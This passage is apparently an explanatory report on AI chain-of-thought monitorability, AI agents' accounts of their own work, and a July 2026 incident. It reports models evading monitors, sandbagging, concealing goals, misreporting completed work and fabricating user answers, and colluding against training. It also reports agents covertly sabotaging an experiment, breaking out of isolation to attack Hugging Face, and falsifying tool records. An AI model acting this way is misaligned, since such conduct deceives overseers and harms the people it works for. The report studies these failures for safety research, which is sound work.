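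According to Redwood Research, this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the accident had raised about deploying the models. It rules out a large effect, but a rare one could escape both measurements. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the runs that the affected grader scores, and the grader marks only those runs down. The pressure then falls on

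0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of all runs, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Average scores would barely move, yet the model might learn not to mention the goal.

Whether so little pressure matters depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. The whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, according to a guess in the review. If seeing the reasoning changed 1 per cent of the grader's scores, which the comparison could not rule out, up to 1.5 billion tokens of training would have been affected. OpenAI ran other experiments on graded reasoning and found that various properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of its released models. Redwood Research found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as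 how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare mention of a bad goal might disappear before those properties change.

The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed statements about goals at roughly 3 per cent. If it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, because training would have removed only those statements. The greater loss would be the early warning that something was wrong with the model.

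### Pressure on the answer that reaches the reasoning

Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly, even when the developer hides that reasoning from every grader. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this can happen, and Redwood Research adds another, which is training new models on the output of old ones.

| Route | How the reasoning can change |
|---|---|
| Shared parameters | The same numbers in the model produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can alter both |
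| Human ratings | Raters who see the reasoning prefer answers that follow pleasant reasoning, and a reward model learns their preferences |
| Repairs to the training tasks | Developers fix the loopholes that models openly discuss, so the remaining cheating is the kind that models don't mention |
| Training on an earlier model's text | The new model can inherit reasoning that was already hard to monitor |

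The third route needs no penalty. Suppose models exploit ten loopholes and discuss seven of them in their reasoning. Developers read the reasoning and close those seven, so in the next training run models can cheat only through the three they did not discuss. The monitor then finds nothing, although it reads as well as it did before. Head office's choice between backup scripts worked the same way.

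Researchers have seen that training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this, together with training on earlier models' text, has a larger effect than accidentally grading the reasoning. It therefore thinks campaigners and company staff would be mistaken to focus on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and colleagues looked for such effects at each stage of making a model. They used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control its reasoning when asked to. A model that scores high on either could, in principle, keep more from a monitor.

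A model's control over its reasoning can rise with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that models have written. Its ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning rises with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at nearly everything, so this problem is not a training mistake they could correct. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

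They call both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some of their trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

### Should developers leave reasoning alone?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue for protecting the chain of thought because it offers a view of a model's intentions that may be easy to lose. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

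They do not ask for a complete ban on grading reasoning, because correcting a model's reasoning directly might make it behave much better, which could be worth a small loss of monitorability. They also decline to recommend that companies show reasoning to the public. Users could report problems, but companies would then have a reason to train the reasoning to look safe, to protect themselves legally or to protect their reputation.

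Opponents can point out that a model's reasoning is often incomplete even when nobody grades it. In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models only for giving wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint. A record can therefore become misleading without any direct training pressure on it.

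These results are more relevant to quick choices than to dangerous plans. A model doesn't need thousands of steps to copy an answer from a hint, so the experiment measures what the model habitually writes down and provides little evidence about what it must write down. Korbak and colleagues make the same criticism of such tests. The objection that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint also applies here. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint, and that for some models more than half of them passed.

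Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on what the hint is about. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The low rate for helpful hints may not matter much for a monitor that looks only for harm, but it matters a great deal for an auditor who wants to know how the model reached its answer. Chua and Evans found that reasoning models did comparatively well, but they caution that they tested only whether models mention a single cue and did not look for encoded reasoning or several influences at once.

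Developers who want to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning for safety need to know what the model can do without writing it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this a condition of any such safety case, because monitoring offers no protection against a catastrophe that a model could cause without writing anything first. It also considers training a second model to translate reasoning that people can no longer follow. Somebody would then have to check the accuracy of the translation too.

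### Models that suspect a test

A model's reasoning can also cast doubt on test results, for example when the model writes that it may be in an evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run.

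Exame reports later figures from an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they voiced a suspicion in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the episodes of real work with Codex that OpenAI analysed. The models could evidently distinguish this test from ordinary work much of the time.

Volkswagen's cars only needed to recognise when they were being tested to pass their emissions tests. When a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, that doesn't prove the suspicion changed its behaviour. But OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

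Suppose 60 of 100 runs mention a possible test, and after further training only 20 do. This fall in measured evaluation awareness could mean that the model has become less suspicious, or that it has learned to leave its suspicions out of its reasoning. If any grader or rater could see the reasoning, researchers can't tell which from the count alone. They would have to make the test look more or less like real work and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

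### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI called models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It had begun to measure how well a model can change its chain of thought when instructed to, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Decoder explains that a low score is better, because a model that can't change its reasoning in this way also can't disguise it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had a very different score. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI's test used more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent.

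OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without the internal monitors catching it. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Financial Express adds that some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning.

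OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. If Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80 per cent of cases, Sol receives 80 flags. Astra could receive 40 because it misbehaves 50 times and the monitor catches the same share, or because it misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches only 40 per cent. To the extent that the flags depended on Astra's reasoning, the decline in monitorability makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

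The reasoning still has some use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity work and found that the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning before exceeding them. A monitor could have used those passages.

Exame reports a more troubling AISI result. The institute used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's simulated work. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. It may have judged some actions harmless because the reasoning explained them plausibly, but OpenAI's system card gives neither a cause nor the number of records. AISI warned that models from one family may share blind spots. It could not easily test this, because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning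 only with OpenAI's own models.

Reading the model's reasoning helped the monitor in Baker's experiment, and other researchers have since found more cases where it helps. A company that adds reasoning to its monitor's input would therefore be wise to measure the miss rate with and without it.

Part of the concern about Astra is its architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers, in which information passes through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Four passes through 80 layers would allow about 320 sequential steps with no written record. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

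Cost is an obstacle to such a standard. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a larger one that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

### Rules for graders and training for clearer reasoning

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. If the rule holds, it removes direct pressure on the chain of thought but not indirect pressure. The earlier accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that somebody has to check that it holds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other developers can report comparable results.

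Outside checks have only begun. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months. They will assess several claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

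Simpler measurements may help outsiders without that access. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A fluent false justification could score well on both, so these ratings are better at detecting reasoning that has become unreadable than reasoning that misleads.

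Some researchers now want to train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which for reasoning C and output Y is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is what remains after reading the reasoning. If a model refuses a certain request half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals whether the model will refuse is worth the full bit, and reasoning that reads the same either way is worth nothing.

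Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose monitorability hadn't fallen, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses. The reward uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to write reasoning just to pass one. But the reward measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether it gives the output's real cause. If a model takes answer (B) from a hint and always writes a false argument for (B) before answering, the argument predicts the answer perfectly.

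When a training method uses a judge, testing the trained model with the same judge would provide little evidence. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore trains models on one judge's verdicts and tests them with three other monitors. One of the three is from the same Qwen family as the judge, so agreement from the other two would be stronger evidence.

None of these methods protects the rest of the transcript. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents left their reasoning unaltered but falsified the records of their tools. Honesty training is meant to make a model's statements about its conduct more accurate, but it doesn't protect the files the model can edit.

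## What AI agents say about their own work, 2025 to 2026

Few people read an agent's reasoning or its whole transcript. A developer who gives a task to a coding agent usually reads a short summary of what it did, and an agent that takes over the work later may have little other information. In training, the model may be writing this summary for a grader.

### Summaries from real coding sessions

In 2026 researchers searched 8,600 sessions from their own work and from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. They found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of the sessions. They defined overselling as an agent writing messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, even though the agent had the accurate information.

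A language model, Claude Opus 5, collected the agent's claims about its work, looked for evidence of each one in the transcript and judged whether any difference between the claim and the evidence would mislead a user. A claim counted even if the agent corrected it later. Overselling was labelled severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued the agent's side in each severe case and could overturn the verdict. The researchers checked samples by hand and revised the instructions several times, mainly to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. Omissions were harder to catch than false statements, so the true rate of overselling may be higher.

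In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user about a planned product and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up the user's choices, saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled, and showed the user a summary of them.

These sessions can't show which model oversells most, because the models worked on different tasks, which weren't assigned at random. Suppose two models both oversell in 1 per cent of easy tasks and 6 per cent of hard ones. If four fifths of the first model's tasks are hard and one fifth of the second's are, their overall rates will be 5 and 2 per cent. A single user can also distort the results. In a companion measurement, which counted agents that weakened the review of their own work, almost half of the severe cases came from one person's sessions.

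Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a much higher rate in the same collection. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one work report from each where they could, and compared the resulting 435 reports with the records of what the agent had done. In 162 of them, or 37 per cent, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. This count includes small mistakes, such as describing a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to click a button to load more. The two rates are compatible if most false claims do little harm.

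Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them. About 69 per cent overstated success, often after the agent had done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, based on a check that had passed for the previous version. Resolving such a claim took a median of three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. The sample includes only claims that users noticed were wrong, so the mix of errors among unnoticed ones may differ.

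### Files that agents said they had read

For the benchmark in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review the same sets of files, for instance to look for security flaws in a billing service. All the files were short enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers credited an agent with reading a file if the agent's tool output included at least one line found only in that file.

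Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In 27 per cent it did not mention the gap, and in 20 per cent it admitted it. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review failed to report 58 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

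These counts give a rough value for the summaries as evidence. Before reading one, a user could put the chance of a complete review at 32 per cent, because 366 of the 1,140 runs were complete. Another 622 runs were incomplete but ended without an admission. A summary that mentions no gap therefore raises the chance to at most

366 / (366 + 622) = 0.37.

The summaries were nearly as uninformative as version B's success line, although an admission was still useful. But the rates do not describe ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

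Requiring agents to delegate part of the review to other agents led them to open more files. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the summary misled the user in 83 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

### Overstatement and plain error

If agents misreport their work through carelessness, they should sometimes claim too little. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, offers a small test of this. In one part of the benchmark, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records.

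The direction of the errors suggests but does not prove that training favoured them. An agent that forgets a step will also tend to overstate its work, because it believes the step is done. Checking whether the agent had the correct information helps distinguish these explanations. The agent with the broken question tool did have it, since all sixteen replies were empty.

A grader that reads only the summary can make overstatement pay better than work. Say it gives 10 points for a finished task and 3 for an honest account of an unfinished one, and the agent finishes 70 tasks in 100. Accurate summaries earn an average of

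0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 points.

Finishing ten more tasks would raise the score to 8.6, while claiming success every time would raise it to 10. If the grader also opens the files and gives nothing for a false claim, claiming success every time scores only 7, which is less than accurate summaries would score.

Real training shows signs of this process. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but did not make the predictions more accurate. They also cite another test in which persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons, so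 some judges are harder to mislead.

Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation in which no grader makes a mistake. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always finishes them, then "finish the task" and "report the task as finished" earn the same score every time. A model could learn the second goal, and nobody would find out until it was given longer or duller work. A better grader would correct grading mistakes, but this problem also needs harder training tasks. Their benchmark cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

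To show that an incentive causes a false report, researchers have to change the incentive and keep the facts the same. An experiment in Anthropic's summer 2026 report did this with models that label other models' transcripts.

### Altered records and false labels in simulations

All the cases in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) are simulations. The team searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave and adjusted those scenarios using particular models, so the rates show that a behaviour recurs but don't reliably show which model is worst. For the two cases of altered work below, the team ran each scenario 20 times per model.

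The labelling experiment used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as to help with mass surveillance. A second model had to label whether the first had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers varied one sentence, which described what would happen to the label. Each percentage comes from 90 attempts.

| Stated use of the label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
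|---|---|---|
| A correct label will train future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| A wrong label will train future models not to refuse | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 27.8 per cent of attempts without the sentence and 85.6 per cent with it. Carelessness or confusion about the task may explain the errors made without the sentence, but not the increase, because the transcripts were identical. The models' own scores were not at stake. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a truthful label would train away behaviour they considered right.

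A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 per cent, but the model then usually declined to give a valid label. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, but the transcripts involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to change records that show a payment to him. DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The founder requested these changes, so they show obedience rather than an agent covering up its own conduct.

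Gemini 3.1 Pro did cover up its own conduct in a third scenario. It objected to an experiment, secretly made it ineffective and posted a summary saying the run had "COMPLETED successfully". The job had finished without errors but had not made the intended change. The agent disclosed what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions. Across 20 runs, it covertly sabotaged the work in 11 and wrote that the situation might be a test in 12.

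### Training a model to admit mistakes

OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled the user in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had more success getting one kind of admission to carry over to another. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one. In both, the user asks whether the answer was true and the assistant replies accurately. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, a method they call self-report fine-tuning.

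The test was much harder. The model had to complete a long task while pursuing a secret goal from its instructions, such as booking flights on only one airline although it cost far more. The instructions also told it to keep the goal confidential. In control runs it had no secret goal. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had one and scored the answers by

F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

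where TP counts correct admissions, FP false admissions and FN secret goals that the model denied. If it admits 97 of 100 secret goals and invents one in 100 control runs, the score is 194/198, or 0.98. That was the average after fine-tuning. The original model never admitted a secret goal, so it scored 0.

Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the goal's details, depending on the task. Giving the model an innocent cover story did not reduce this share in three of the four tasks.

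The fine-tuned model still pursued its secret goals as often as before, and it admitted to having one whether or not it had achieved it, so its admissions revealed its instructions but not its actions. In the backup example, an operator would learn that the program had been told to skip uploads, but not which nights it had skipped. The goals were also in the prompt, where the model could read them. A model might find it harder to report a goal it had picked up in training.

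*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tried related honesty training on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and compared it with the paper's own method, a trained observer. Honesty training scored an average AUROC of 0.864 (1 is perfect), or 0.884 with a prompt that asked for honesty, while the observer scored 0.907. Honesty training did better than the observer on flattery but worse on reward hacking. Its examples came from a different model, which may have lowered its scores.

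### Confessions

An agent that admits in its summary that it took a shortcut may lose points for it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty for admitting shortcuts. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second report, the confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

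A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the points from cheating and earns more for the admission. Under the earlier penalties on reasoning, by contrast, a model lost points for revealing its intention.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all answers, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9 per cent if the model broke instructions in half its answers, and 22 per cent if it did so in a fifth.

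One objection is that grading a confession still requires knowing whether the model cheated. If the grader could reliably recognise cheating, the developer could penalise it directly and would not need a confession. Otherwise, the model might deceive the grader in its confession too.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that the grader can be fooled. They reply that it only has to be easier to convince with the truth than with a lie. If a is the chance that it accepts an honest admission and d the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more when

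a > d.

Even a poor grader that accepts half of all false denials will reward honesty more often than lying if it accepts more than half of honest admissions. It is expected to accept that many because a model that cheated can point to where it did so, and checking one specific fault is easier than searching a whole answer for unknown ones.

An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports them. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence even when the sentence was the wrong length, and the grader increasingly accepted these false labels. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

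A miscounted sentence is easy to prove, though. If misconduct leaves no evidence that the grader can see, a will be close to d and the reward will favour the truth only slightly. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this problem with their two reporters, which earned the same score wherever people could not tell their answers apart. Honesty learned on checkable cases might carry over to cases that cannot be checked, as it did for Li's team, but the word-count experiment does not test that.

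Giving the grader the run's records would raise a relative to d. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a work report with those records. It caught 87 per cent of unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 60 per cent when simply asked to find them. The detector's verdicts depend on the quality of the records, which is one reason to keep some records outside the harness.

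Barak and colleagues also report results from a newer round of training. It made the model more likely to admit misbehaviour but made little difference where there was nothing to admit, so the model had not simply learned to confess to everything. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit doing so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

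They see confessions as a complement to the chain of thought. A model may answer honestly about its listed instructions but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

Confessions and self-report fine-tuning both adjust the same weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so honesty training could affect that work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch on only when they question the model.

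### Lie detectors in training

A detector that reads a model's internal activity might supply some of the knowledge a grader lacks. But if the detector's output affects training, the model may learn to evade it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when such training produces honesty or evasion.

The dataset contained about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the facts. A detector trained on 5 per cent of the examples helped label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. This scoring imitates a hurried human rater who prefers a pleasant falsehood unless the detector flags it.

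If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot predict which, a lie earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

That is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third, so even a mediocre detector should be enough, but in the experiments it was not. Models trained with GRPO, a method in which a model tries several answers of its own and learns from their scores, lied in more than 85 per cent of answers once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75 per cent of lies. They had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The random back-checks in Gujarat did not have this weakness, because auditors could not tell which readings the colleges would repeat.

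DPO trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, so models trained this way had much less chance to search for such lies. These results come from three of the trained models.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The outcome also depended on how far training let the model drift. GRPO maximises

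R − βD,

where R is the reward, D measures how much the model's answers differ from those of the model it started from, and β sets the cost of that difference. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a low β produced models that mostly told undetected lies, while raising it brought the rate of lying towards zero. The starting models had already had honesty training, so staying close to them meant staying fairly honest.

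Cundy and Gleave used small Llama models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and don't know whether the results hold for much larger ones. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies get past them. Developers of reasoning models have also been lowering β. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, and a separate monitor, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

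## Falsified transcripts in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also falsified some of the tool records that a detector like Yang and colleagues' relies on.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,300 transcripts, all of which included the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers used an unreleased research model and the rest used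 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A check that never ran

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

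The agents found a way to produce the right flag for any task without breaking in. This took them less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw to obtain the flag.

OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks. Instead, the agents spent days trying to deceive a reader when there was none. In the auditor's calculation, p is the chance that somebody checks a report. Here p was zero, but the agents behaved as if it were close to one because they were responding to a penalty they had only read about.

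Training may still have contributed. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that produced the research model, and that some of it was rewarded. But its examples involve copied answers and unauthorised tool use, so they don't show that training rewarded falsified records.

### False tool records

At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering their transcripts. The language model that searched for this interest seems to have applied the definition narrowly. Earlier, looser estimates, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the grader, were around 50 per cent.

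At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false tool records. Some show a different command from the one that ran, and others show output that the command did not produce. A hash chain containing these false records would still have verified. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". Anyone who reads that entry can see that something is wrong, but a plausible output might have passed unnoticed.

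The practice spread quickly because agents shared what they learned. By the end of 9 July, at least 30 transcripts contained false tool records. One agent, which had taken on coordinating hundreds of others, devoted more than 15 per cent of its assignments to manipulating transcripts. Such sharing would be a problem for Byzantine methods, because copies of one model may all start to misreport within a day.

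All the false records that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers saw no agent falsify records on a large scale to pass its task. Agents warned one another not to try falsifying records on a real flag yet, because a failed attempt could leave incriminating evidence in the transcript. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the test shut them down. The falsification may have stayed small because the agents ran out of time.

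Many agents had already seen their flag and wanted to remove that part of the transcript. False tool records couldn't remove it, since they affected only later entries, and preparing them left visible traces. The investigators found no agent that had managed to rewrite an earlier entry. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme protects past entries with cryptography, but these transcripts seem to have been protected because they were kept where the agents couldn't reach them.

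Some agents recognised this. They could find logs of their actions on their own machines and often edited them, but they usually understood that a grader was unlikely to use those copies. One described such a log in its reasoning as "Not source of truth". Another expected the grader to see the original anyway, but considered deleting its local files in case that helped. Editing these logs did not change the transcripts the investigators read.

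### The intended reader

Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they said it was to deceive the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. The strongest known examples were aimed at Hugging Face and other hacking targets. One agent, for instance, submitted malicious code to Hugging Face and described it as temporary network diagnostics. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. But a false tool record misleads anyone who relies on it, even if the agent meant to deceive only the grader.

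A search found no plans by the agents to alter their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read about the cheating there. The investigators suggest that the agents may have known that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, or that training may have left them unconcerned about graders reading it. They also suggest that the agents may have drawn on the ExploitGym paper or general knowledge of how such graders work.

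If training was the reason, the incident would support rules against grading a model's reasoning, but the investigators could not tell these explanations apart. The unaltered reasoning was still useful because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company was not running this system on these tests in July.

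### Gaps in the transcripts

The true number of falsified transcripts is probably higher than 96. The search missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including false records made by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had not detected any false tool records.

Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had falsified tool records until their third visit to OpenAI, when the company gave them a much larger set of transcripts. Before that, they had worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set contained about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, its report would presumably have covered the agents' interest in tampering but not their success at it.

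To check the larger set, the team took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. If agents outside the set had written 5 per cent of all the messages, a sample of this size would contain at most one unexplained message only about 4 per cent of the time. The set therefore probably includes nearly all the agents that posted, but this check can't find agents that only read the board.

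Many transcripts were also incomplete. Some ended early, and others had lost a stretch of activity when the agent's machine reset. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and used 20 exact ones from OpenAI to check their method.

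Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, often running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In its account of the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face, it did not clearly say that the agent had been deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but aren't confident they would have detected one.

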